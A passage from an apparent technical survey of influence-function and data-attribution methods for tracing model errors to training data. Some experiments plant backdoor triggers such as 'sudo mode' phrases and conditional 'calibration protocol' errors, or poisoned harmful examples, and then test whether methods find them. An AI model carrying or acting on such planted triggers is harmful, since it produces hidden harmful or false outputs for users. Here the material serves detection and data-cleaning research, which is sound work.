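The precision column is more informative because, when noise is rare, a method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still return mostly clean examples. In the original experiment with BART-base, BM25 had an area under the ROC curve of 82.05 on the Wales–Scotland swap, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 7.70.

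CEA did much worse here than in its original test, where its area under the ROC curve was between 97.8 and 99.7. Model size may be one reason, and the choice of outputs to contrast may be another. Wu and colleagues used 50 summaries with the error and 50 correct summaries of inputs on which the model had made no mistake, rather than minimal edits of the wrong summaries. If CEA used these summaries too, the words unrelated to the swap no longer cancelled out, and CEA lost its main advantage. The paper also gives no checkpoint, learning rate or number of steps for its version of CEA. The result shows only that CEA can fail on larger models.

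DDA needs to subtract the base model's score to work well. On LLaMA2 with the England–China swap, the full method's precision in the top 500 was 71.0%. It fell to 45.8% without the averaging and to 15.8% without the subtraction, compared with 50.8% for BM25. In the top 1,000, the full method's precision was 68.8%, and its recall was the same because there were 1,000 planted examples. Deleting the top 1,000 would therefore have left about 310 planted examples in the data and removed about as many clean ones.

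For one query, an article about a cricket match between England and Sri Lanka, the highest-ranked training summaries included one about "China captain Alastair Cook" and one about fog in southern China that had cancelled flights in London. These examples are convincing, but the model's summary of the cricket article began with the non-word "Unterscheidungable", so the fine-tuning may not have gone well. Wu and colleagues did not retrain any model after deleting the examples.

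### Other methods that build on these ideas

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also score training examples by their losses under two altered copies of a model. They train one copy to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely, for ten steps each. To test the scores, they took one training step on the three highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. It changed by an average of 101% of its original value when the scores used both copies, 83% when they used only the copy that made the text less likely, and 23% when they used only the copy that made it more likely.

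They also trained a small model on literary texts and retrained it without the highest-ranked examples for four generated passages. The loss on these passages rose more than it did after deleting examples chosen by BM25 or two other methods. For error tracing, though, the approach has the weakness that CEA was designed to avoid, because pushing the model away from a wrong sentence doesn't indicate which sentence would have been right. The score is also an absolute value, so it can't distinguish examples that support the text from examples that oppose it.

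In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) retrained larger models in a related test that used questions instead of articles. They chose 20 entities and substituted another entity in half of the training answers that named each one. For example, the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" had the answer Canada instead of Italy. After fine-tuning on this data, Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted wrong entity for 44% of new questions about these entities, compared with 2% without it. Their queries were the questions that a model answered with the planted entity in all five attempts. They deleted the ten highest-ranked training examples for each entity and retrained. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the planted answer to these questions.

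| Examples deleted by | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

The gradient cosine almost eliminated the error in the largest model without using a corrected output for contrast. The answers are only a word or two long, so a contrast would cancel little, as with copied sentences in translation.

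The deletion may have had such a large effect because the training set contained about as many right answers as wrong ones. It removed at most ten of the roughly 62 wrong answers per entity, but with the evidence so nearly balanced, that may have been enough to change the model's answers. Right and wrong answers are seldom so evenly balanced when errors occur naturally.

Some of the improvement would probably have occurred anyway, because Jiao and colleagues selected questions that one trained model had got wrong every time, and another training run on the same data would probably get some of them right by chance. Even the BM25 deletions brought the rate down from 100% to 27% on the largest model, although BM25 had found only 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50. The five runs behind each figure are repeated answers from a model that was retrained only once. The gap between 1.0% for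 the cosine and 23.0% for LESS, which also relies on cosine similarity, could therefore be partly due to chance in a single training run.

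## Tracing wrong answers and explanations in large language models

The wrong answers in the DATE-LM test were only a word or two long. Large language models usually write much longer answers, and the error may be a single wrong number after several correct sentences, or an explanation that doesn't support a correct result.

Developers usually fine-tune models of this size with LoRA. If A and B are the two thin matrices beside a frozen weight matrix W, the layer uses

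W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 4, B is 4,096 × 4 and A is 4 × 4,096. Adding such pairs to two matrices in each of the 32 attention layers of Llama-2-7B gives about 2.1 million trainable numbers, or 0.03% of the model. One example's gradient takes up 8 megabytes instead of many gigabytes. However, the search covers only the fine-tuning data, and the error may come from pretraining.

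Long answers dilute the signal from a single wrong token, as long sentences did in translation. For example, a training question might ask whether a car key is about 2 inches or 2 feet long. The answer correctly explains that 2 feet is too long but then ends with the letter for 2 feet, so a single wrong letter follows more than twenty correct words. Yu and colleagues showed how badly this can affect a search by teaching a model invented rules for sending objects to different queues, then looking for the documents behind its answers. One document that stated the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and its highest-scoring tokens were irrelevant object names. When they switched to the log-odds loss, the words that gave the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

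Pretraining data is rarely public, so outsiders usually can't search it. *DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by continuing a model's pretraining on invented articles, so researchers know the source of each answer. *LoRIF* (2026) tests an influence method on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, two models whose developers publish their training data. Another language model rated the top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF's method averaged 3.04 and 2.91 on the two models, compared with 2.49 and 2.24 for LoGra. A relevance rating doesn't show that the example caused the output. With averages of about 3 out of 5, many of the top results must also have been only loosely related.

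### The case against influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on data that fell into known groups, then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each query came from the query's own group. They compared plain gradient products, LiSSA and DataInf with a much simpler method, representation similarity, which compares the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the query with that of each training example. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token.

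The first task mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless instructions. The second used sentences with five emotions, ten kinds of sentence transformation (such as reversing the word order) and ten templates for arithmetic problems. In the third task, phrases such as "sudo mode" triggered harmful answers, and the correct group to trace them to was the training examples with the same trigger. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

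| Task | Share of data in the right group | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic templates | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 17% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

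For a query about insider trading, DataInf's top result was advice on recycling paper, and the other two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft first. When harmful examples were rare, these influence methods did poorly on both models, though less so on Mistral than on Llama. When harmful examples made up half of the data, the influence methods did much better, with accuracies of 92.5% to 95% on Llama.

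Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the inverse Hessian contributes almost nothing. With damping λ, a direction with curvature h gets the weight 1/(h + λ). A LoRA Hessian has very little curvature in most directions, so nearly all the weights are close to 1/λ, and the method reduces to a gradient product. This would explain why LiSSA and gradient products gave nearly identical results. But the argument fails in the few directions that do curve, and training gradients tend to lie largely in those directions. With λ = 0.1 and h = 1, the correct weight is 0.91, not 1/λ = 10. Curvature did help in some of the earlier tests on LoRA models, so the approximations used here may be partly to blame, as LiSSA ran for only ten steps.

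The second proposed cause is that fine-tuning has no clear end point, so the model may not have converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate throughout.

Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental. They argue that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance but raised the success rate by 90.71 points. This is a good argument against measuring influence by distance, but it doesn't apply to influence scores, which multiply the shift by the query's gradient and can therefore be very different for two shifts of equal length.

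The tests also favored representation similarity. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject, and reversing a sentence is a different instruction from removing its vowels, so a method that recognizes similar prompts will do well whether or not the examples it finds caused the output. Similarity may help less with school science questions, where a wrong answer looks much like a right one. Even in the harmful-data task, its top 20 results contained only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral. Random picking would find 8%.

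### Representation Gradient Tracing

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the same group (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), a method based on hidden states. A hidden state describes the model's input but doesn't indicate whether the target answer is right. RepT therefore also uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state, which gives the direction in which that state would have to change to make the target more or less likely.

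The first step is to choose a layer. RepT runs a small set of examples through the model, compares the hidden states of neighbouring layers, and picks the layer where they differ most. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one. For each example z, it then joins two lists of numbers into a signature:

h(z) = [H(z), g(z)]

H(z) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole question, and g(z) is the gradient at the first token of the answer. Joined together, they form the signature of an example. The score is the cosine between the signatures of a training example and the query. The dot product of two signatures adds the dot product of their hidden states to that of their gradients, so a high score can come from a similar question, a similar correction to the hidden state, or both. In Li and colleagues' tests on harmful data, using both parts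 worked better than using either alone, and averaging over all tokens made the results worse.

RepT can also locate the responsible words within a training example. It scales the gradient at every answer token to length one, sums these gradients over the query's answer, and takes the dot product of that sum with the gradient at each token of the training answer. In one test, a model gave the element with atomic number 47 as Na (sodium) instead of Ag (silver). RepT ranked a training example about an ancient Roman coin highly and gave its largest token score to the "Na" in the claim that the coin was almost pure Na. An editor could then correct that word and keep the rest of the example.

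The researchers planted this error and one other. They added 100 false answers to 900 ordinary instruction examples, replacing Ag with Na in one dataset and Canada with Korea in another. Three fine-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters repeated the errors in their answers to 78% to 87% of 150 new questions. The table shows precision for Llama-3-8B. The base rate is 10%, and precision in the top 100 equals recall.

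| Method | Ag → Na, top 10 | Ag → Na, top 100 | Canada → Korea, top 10 | Canada → Korea, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.331 |
| DataInf | 0.777 | 0.346 | 0.583 | 0.281 |
| TracIn | 0.856 | 0.415 | 0.672 | 0.379 |
| LESS | 0.474 | 0.212 | 0.675 | 0.255 |
| LoGra | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.240 | 0.305 |
| RepT | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.904 | 0.882 |

The older methods were good enough here for spotting a pattern by reading ten examples, but they missed more than half of the noisy examples. In two other tests, 5% of 5,000 examples were harmful or contained a trigger. RepT's precision in the top 250 was at least 0.966 in both tests on all three models. For the trigger, the other methods did little better than the base rate, partly because of differences in answer length. When the loss is averaged over tokens, short answers tend to have larger gradients than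 long ones, so they dominate a ranking by dot product.

RepT is also fast because it stores only two vectors the size of a hidden state for each example. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, it took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 10.28 for DataInf. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. On Llama-2-70B, RepT and LESS each took about five hours, but RepT's precision in the top 100 was 0.985, compared with 0.380 for LESS.

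These scores are close to perfect, but the searches were easy. The false answers were all about silver or Canada, and the rest of the pool consisted of general instructions, such as tips for staying healthy. A search for "Na" or "Korea" would probably have found most of the false answers, but Li and colleagues did not include a keyword search for comparison. The translation pools were harder to search because they contained hundreds of correct sentences about August alongside the wrong ones. Li and colleagues also did not delete the retrieved examples and retrain the model, so their results don't show whether removing those examples would correct its answers.

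### What an influence score measures

A third paper from the group suggests a different reason for the earlier failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that methods often disagree because they answer different questions, even when each answers its own question accurately. They define the influence of a training example k on a query q as

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)]

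where θ is the trained model, θ′ is the model after a change involving k, and E averages over the randomness of training. Using this definition requires three choices:

- **The behaviour measured, B.** This could be the loss on the whole answer, the loss on part of it, or the model's preference for one answer over another.
- **The change made to the example.** One can delete it, give it more weight, or take an extra training step on it.
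- **The training process that follows.** The model might retrain from scratch, take one step, or move to the nearest new minimum.

Leave-one-out retraining, TracIn and the influence function differ in how they change the example and in the training they assume. All three usually measure the loss on the query, but the definition does not require this.

Li and colleagues separated these choices from approximation error by using a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, which is small enough to compute each quantity almost exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings based on the query's loss and on its logit (the raw score for the right class before the model turns scores into probabilities) had a τ of 0.408. Rankings based on deleting an example and on giving it a large extra weight had a τ of 0.771. Rankings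 based on one training step and on a move to the nearest new minimum had a τ of only 0.043, so they were almost unrelated, although neither was wrong. In a small neural network, even deletion and reweighting gave unrelated rankings.

If one measure always rises when another does, as log-odds rises with probability, both rank the training examples in the same order for a given query. Yu and colleagues used queries with a single answer token, so log-odds only rescaled the query's gradient. The improvement they found must have come from the training documents, where the new loss changed the relative weights of different tokens.

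### Wrong answers and mismatched explanations

The choice of behaviour had a large effect on Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with explanations. They left 4,000 examples clean. In 500 they changed the answer to a wrong choice but kept the correct explanation, as in the car-key example. In another 500 they kept the right answer but swapped in an explanation from a different question. In one of these, the question is which of "several", "some", "many" and "where" is the odd one out, and the answer is correctly given as "where", but the explanation is that water is wet.

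They ran four methods (gradient similarity, TracIn, TRAK and LESS) with four measures of behaviour. Response loss averages over the whole response, and explanation loss only over the explanation. The answer logit is the raw score of the answer letter, and the answer margin is that score minus the score of the strongest competing choice:

margin = z(answer) − max z(other choices)

Like the contrastive query in translation, the margin sets the right answer against a wrong one.

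The answer logit and margin found wrong answers with areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method, while explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the base rate of 0.10. Explanation loss was better at finding mismatched explanations, scoring 0.596 with gradient similarity, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. Response loss covers both the answer and the explanation, but it was better at finding bad explanations than wrong answers, probably because the one-letter answer contributes little to the average. The same pattern occurred with Gemma-2-9B (best scores of 0.960 for wrong answers and 0.755 for explanations) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.971 and 0.731).

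An explanation loss can't distinguish examples with wrong answers from clean ones because both have correct explanations. Bad explanations are probably harder to find because the fault is spread over many words, most of which would be fine in another answer.

Representation similarity, which had done well in the 2024 tests, scored 0.100 for wrong answers and 0.102 for bad explanations, the same as random picking. The hidden state after the question is the same whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. When Li and colleagues combined the similarity with gradients from both the query and the training example, the scores rose to 0.984 and 0.509. Using the gradient from only one of them gave no improvement in the middle layers. This supports the basic idea of RepT, but the choice of layer mattered a lot. In the last layer tested, the normalised version of the combined score reached only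 0.320 and 0.116.

### Deleting the examples and retraining

Li and colleagues also planted an error that depended on two conditions. In 500 of 5,000 ScienceQA examples, the question belonged to a "Review Set", contained a note about a "calibration protocol", and had a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and had the right answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that met both conditions. For each method, they deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained three times.

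| Method and measure | Planted examples deleted | Planted answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 11% | 80.9% |
| LESS, answer margin | 24% | 80.3% |
| Representation similarity | 49% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| Deleting exactly the planted examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing a quarter of the planted examples had almost no effect, while removing three quarters worked as well as removing all of them. For amounts in between, the results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 35 to 41 points. Deleting a small share of the wrong answers was enough in the DATE-LM test, where the training data contained about as many right answers as wrong ones. Here no example that met both conditions had the right answer, so there was less data to counteract the remaining planted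 examples. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed in any of these runs.

The query also had to reproduce the error. When it contained the trigger and the wrong answer, TracIn with the answer logit reached an area of 0.872. When it lacked the trigger or used the right answer as its target, no method that used a measure of behaviour exceeded 0.309. A user who reports only the wrong answer, without the exact prompt, may therefore leave out the most important information for the search. Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS never exceeded 0.221, even when the query contained both the trigger and the wrong answer.

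### The same comparison on images

The choice of measure also mattered for mislabelled images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of them wrong labels. Using 5,000 correctly labelled pictures as queries, they ranked the training examples with each measure by their estimated harm to correct classification. They then deleted the top 10% of each ranking and retrained. The last column gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

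| Method | Measure | Area under the precision-recall curve | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Logit of the right class | 0.602 | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Margin | 0.468 | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Logit of the right class | 0.421 | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Margin | 0.587 | +2.21 |
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | +0.62 |
| Gradient similarity | Logit of the right class | 0.345 | −0.45 |
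| Gradient similarity | Margin | 0.402 | +0.24 |
| Random picks | None | 0.198 | −1.67 |

TracIn looks clearly worse than LiSSA when both use the default loss. Switching to the logit makes TracIn the best method in the table but makes LiSSA worse. Of the 4,500 pictures TracIn selected using the logit, about 3,700 had wrong labels, compared with about 2,400 when it used the loss. A comparison that uses only the loss could therefore lead someone to reject a good method.

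Compared with deleting the same number of pictures at random, TracIn's choices improved accuracy by 4.87 points with the logit and 2.73 with the loss. These gains are uncertain. Deleting only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, and deleting a random 1% lowered it by 2.58 points, more than deleting a random 10% did. Losing 450 of 45,000 pictures shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so some of these changes must come from variation in training.

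### Faults that no single token carries

Some faults are a general tendency, and no particular word is wrong. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure such a tendency with a direction v in the model's hidden states, for example one that separates malicious replies from ordinary ones. They replace the query's loss with the strength of the hidden state a(x) along that direction, so the score becomes

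∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were faulty: mistakes in school maths, bad medical advice, insecure code and objectionable opinions. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Their method reduced malicious replies more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Some faulty examples did far more harm than others. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave a maliciousness score of about 1 out of 100, but training on only the highest-ranked examples gave one roughly ten times as high.

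Simply projecting each training example's hidden state onto v was about 20 times faster and often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, even if training on many of them makes the model's replies more malicious. The experiment measured malice and sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether removing the wrong sums improved the model's arithmetic.

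Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 labelled features of the hidden states, then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change its coefficients. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. However, the linear model is a weak basis for choosing which examples to remove, because it predicted refusals with only 69.6% accuracy on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, where always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%.

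### Choosing what to measure

An influence search should measure the part of the output that is wrong. For a wrong final answer, the measurement is the logit of that answer or its margin over the right one, and for a bad explanation it is the loss on the explanation's words. Masking the irrelevant words in a mistranslation follows the same principle. If it isn't clear which part is at fault, running the search once for each part is better than averaging over the whole response.

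The best measure also depends on the method, so several are worth testing on planted noise first. A developer could corrupt a few dozen examples in the way the reported error suggests, fine-tune a model on the data, and check which combination of measure and method ranks the corrupted examples highest. Testing more measures adds little computation, because only the query's gradient changes and the training examples' gradients can be reused.

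The planted noise should be about as rare as the real noise probably is. In the image experiment, TracIn with the logit scored 0.800 when 40% of the labels were wrong but only 0.329 when 5% were. The training data should also include correct examples on the same subject as the planted ones, such as true answers about Canada alongside the false ones. Otherwise a method can succeed just by recognising the subject, as representation similarity did in the 2024 tests.

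## Finding noisy examples when no particular error has been reported

Every search so far has started from an error in a model's output. Developers often want to clean a training set before anyone reports an error, when they have no wrong output to use as a query. They can instead compute self-influence, which uses every training example as its own query, or run a trusted-set search, which uses a small collection of examples known, or at least assumed, to be correct.

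### Self-influence

Using the same example as both training example and query gives

s(z, z) = (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This score estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model were trained without z. It is low when other examples teach the model to predict z's target, and high when the model could only have learned the target from z itself. Wrong targets often score high because the rest of the data supports a different answer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the model as "bending excessively" to fit such examples.

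Rare but correct examples get high scores for the same reason. If only one sentence pair in a corpus contains a technical term, deleting that pair leaves the model with no example of how to translate it. The earlier toy model, which fits y = θx to three clean points and the corrupted point (2,8), shows both effects.

| Point | Loss | Self-influence | Actual rise in its own loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
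| (2,8) | 10.89 | 4.84 | 7.11 |
| (3,3) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (2,2) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| (1,1) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The corrupted point ranks first, but the correct point (3,3) scores five times as high as (2,2). In this model, self-influence equals the loss multiplied by x²/9, so it rises with how badly the model fits the target and how far the input is from zero. After actual retraining, the corrupted point and (3,3) score almost the same.

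For TracIn, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient, summed over the checkpoints. Cosine similarity is useless here because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself.

The use of self-influence to find wrong labels goes back to Koh and Liang, who trained a spam filter on 4,147 emails after flipping the labels of a random 10%. They simulated a reviewer who reads the emails in order of self-influence and corrects every flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this order repaired the data after fewer checks than either a random order or one that put the highest-loss emails first. The ranking only decides the reading order, so a rare but correctly labeled email stays in the data after a few seconds of review.

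Schioppa and colleagues applied the idea to translation, using Arnoldi iteration to compute the scores. They drew 4,096 pairs from WMT17, a fairly clean German–English corpus, and shuffled the translations of 256 of them (6%). Average precision in finding the shuffled pairs was 54% with all layers but 28% with the last three decoder layers. They then tested the method on ParaCrawl, which has 100 million pairs and natural noise. Training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence gave a BLEU score of 30.8, compared with 17.8 for the whole corpus. Keeping 1% gave 19.6, which they attribute to the remaining sentences being too simple for the model to learn much from. They also used self-influence to filter data already selected by the winner of a 2018 corpus-filtering competition, which raised BLEU from 36.32 to 37.38.

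### How stable the ranking is

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova examined self-influence in more detail in *Make Every Example Count*. They call the high-scoring examples outliers, a term that covers examples with wrong labels, ambiguous questions or unusual inputs, as well as those that are hard to learn.

They trained each model twice, with a different batch size, data order and set of initial parameters, and compared the two rankings. They fine-tuned one model, LongT5, a Transformer for long inputs, on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with Wikipedia passages and short answers. Its two runs shared 78% to 88% of their top tenth, depending on the layers and the method. For a translation model trained on ParaCrawl, the overlap was 41% to 65%. Ordinary influence functions had reached at most 33% in K and Søgaard's tests. One likely reason is that the product of two different gradients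 can change sign from run to run, while the product of a gradient with itself is never negative.

The rankings were much less stable when the model changed. In the next table, churn is the share of test questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly.

| Difference between the two LongT5 models | Churn | Overlap, first layers | Correlation, first layers | Overlap, last layers | Correlation, last layers |
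|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order, initial parameters | 8.6% | 78% | 0.78 | 88% | 0.93 |
| 220 or 770 million parameters | 12.8% | 68% | 0.63 | 42% | 0.43 |
| Type of attention | 13.5% | 61% | 0.59 | 42% | 0.29 |

Rankings from the last layers were the most stable when only the training settings changed, but the least stable when the architecture changed. A high score therefore depends on the model as well as the example, since a question that a small model has to memorise may be easy for a larger one. This is a problem when trying to save compute by scoring the data with a small model and then training a large one on the cleaned data. Bejan and colleagues recommend caution and kept the architecture fixed in their cleaning experiments.

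### Deleting the highest scores

Bejan and colleagues then deleted the examples with the highest self-influence and retrained the model. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the right answer. The Wikipedia task was to recognise toxic comments, and its figures are accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Share kept | Score with all data | Score after filtering |
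|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl | News from 2017 | 10% | 21.36 BLEU | 30.45 BLEU |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 90% | 63.97 F1 | 63.06 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 98% | 80.17 F1 | 79.72 F1 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95% | 20.55 F1 | 23.52 F1 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 95% | 92.61% | 93.15% |
| Wikipedia comments | News-site comments | 90% | 95.28% | 95.42% |

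Filtering lowered the scores on both question-answering datasets when the test questions came from the same source as the training data. The paper attributes this to the test set containing the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned the errors is marked correct for repeating them. TriviaQA is also a clean dataset, written by trivia enthusiasts, so its outliers are probably more often difficult questions than wrong ones. Deleting 10% of it lowered F1 to 76.96. Each filtered score is the best of three choices of layers, so the small gains on the comments are weak evidence that filtering helps.

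The large gain on ParaCrawl came under unusually favorable conditions. According to Bejan and colleagues, over 90% of the corpus is noise. Even on the full corpus, training for 200,000 steps of 128 pairs covers only about a quarter of the 100 million pairs, so deleting most of them did the model little harm.

The scores also came from a model trained on WMT17, as in the study by Schioppa and colleagues. Each score measures how much a model trained on fairly clean translations would have to change to fit a given ParaCrawl pair. This isn't strictly self-influence, because the model had never seen the ParaCrawl pairs, so removing one from its training data would change nothing. The method is close to a trusted-set search with six million trusted pairs, so someone with only the noisy corpus can't expect the same result.

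### Why planted noise is easier to find

To test how well self-influence finds errors, Bejan and colleagues shuffled the answers of a random 10% of Natural Questions. When they computed the scores from the last layers, the top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of these planted errors. The top 20% contained only 29%, so deleting just those examples would have missed most of the planted errors, and about 85% of the deleted examples would have been ones whose answers had not been shuffled. Bejan and colleagues suggest that the data already contained other outliers that ranked even higher.

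They also looked at natural noise, using 205 random examples that human experts had checked. None of the examples with wrong answers ranked in the top 20%, and most were in the lowest and middle parts of the ranking. The dataset's creators had judged 16% of its annotations to be wrong. At that rate, about 33 of the 205 would be wrong, and a random ranking would put six or seven of them in the top 20%. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that self-influence finds these errors.

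This is probably because planted errors are random, while natural ones often follow a pattern. A randomly chosen wrong answer contradicts the examples around it, and no other examples support it. But an annotator who misunderstands the instructions makes the same mistake many times, and software that misaligns one page of a website will probably misalign the next in the same way. These repeated errors support one another, as correct examples do.

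In the toy model, suppose the data contains ten copies of the corrupted point (2,8) instead of one. The fit moves to θ = 3.22, and the self-influence of each copy falls from 4.84 to 0.18. The correct points (2,2) and (3,3) now score 1.46 and 7.41, so deleting from the top of the list removes good data first. The August pairs would be hard to find for the same reason, because the wrong translations outnumber the correct ones and the model is likely to give the correct ones lower probability.

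In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested several kinds of planted error on three image datasets and three tables of numerical data. Self-influence was the best score for finding randomly flipped labels, but it did worse when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and much worse when all the wrong labels were in one class. In another test, they mixed pictures of one type of clothing into a set of handwritten digits and labelled them as digits. The network learned the false labels with 100% accuracy, and none of the scores could separate these pictures from the clean data.

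They also made one class in each table rare without changing its labels. On one table, self-influence after the first epoch picked out every example of the rare class. This is useful for finding rare events, but a developer who deleted those examples would have removed the whole class.

Most other recent tests also used random label flips. When Panda and colleagues ranked their mislabelled digits by self-influence, f-INE found 13.85% more of the errors than TRAK and 3.83% more than influence functions. Vitel and Chhabra flipped 20% of the labels in their comparison of layers. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports that self-influence identified noisy examples in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, better than influence on a validation set did. Its precision was 86.1% at a selection rate of 20% and 100% at rates above 50%. Precision normally falls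 as the selection rate rises, so this figure is hard to compare with the others.

### A curriculum instead of a cut-off

Useful and harmful examples are mixed throughout a self-influence ranking, so any cut-off loses some good data and keeps some bad, much as it did in the search for single translation errors. Bejan and colleagues therefore kept all the data and divided the ranking into 5 to 25 bins of equal size. An algorithm then adjusted how often each bin was used as training went on.

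They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try every machine to learn what it pays but wants to spend most of the money on the best one. Here, each bin is a machine. At every training step, the algorithm picks a bin at random according to its current probabilities, trains the model on a batch from that bin, and receives a reward that reflects how useful the batch was. One version of the reward is the relative fall in the loss:

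reward = 1 − L(θₜ₊₁) / L(θₜ)

The other is the cosine between the gradient of the training batch and that of a batch from the development set, the held-out data that developers use for tuning. In the standard form of the algorithm, Exp3, bin k has a weight wₖ, and its probability is

pₖ = (1 − γ) wₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ + γ / K

where K is the number of bins. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the chosen bin by exp(η · reward / pₖ), where η is a small learning rate. Dividing by pₖ makes up for the fact that it tries some bins less often than others. The term γ/K keeps every bin in occasional use, so the algorithm can return to a bin that becomes useful later.

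The cosine reward compares training data with held-out examples, so it is itself a small trusted-set search. With this reward, self-influence only sorts the data into bins, and the development set determines which bins to use.

| Training on ParaCrawl | BLEU after 10,000 steps | BLEU after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 13.75 | 21.36 |
| The 10% with the lowest self-influence | 26.80 | 30.45 |
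| Curriculum, 5 bins | 21.45 | 27.48 |
| Curriculum, 10 bins | 25.50 | 30.45 |
| Curriculum, 25 bins | 24.13 | 31.38 |

The curriculum started more slowly because it had to learn which bins were useful. With 25 bins, it soon stopped using the 92% of the data with the highest scores, a cut-off close to the best fixed one. It used the lowest 4% only about a third of the time, which fits the earlier finding that the sentences with the very lowest scores are overly simple.

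On Natural Questions, where filtering had hurt performance, the curriculum raised F1 slightly, from 63.97 to 64.33. On the toxic comments, F1 rose from 67.37 to 70.56 with ten bins but only to 67.58 with 25. There the algorithm heavily used the bin with the highest self-influence, which a filter would have deleted first.

The lead of 0.93 BLEU over the best filter is uncertain, because the researchers chose the curriculum's settings by grid search and did not report repeated runs. The more impressive result is that the curriculum came close to the best cut-off without anyone having to choose one. As a control on Natural Questions, they formed the bins by passage length, word rarity, question type, or the overlap between question and passage. None of these raised F1 by more than 0.23 points, so the flexible schedule alone doesn't explain the gains.

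### Searching with a trusted set

A trusted-set search averages the influence of a training example over m examples q₁, …, qₘ that should be correct:

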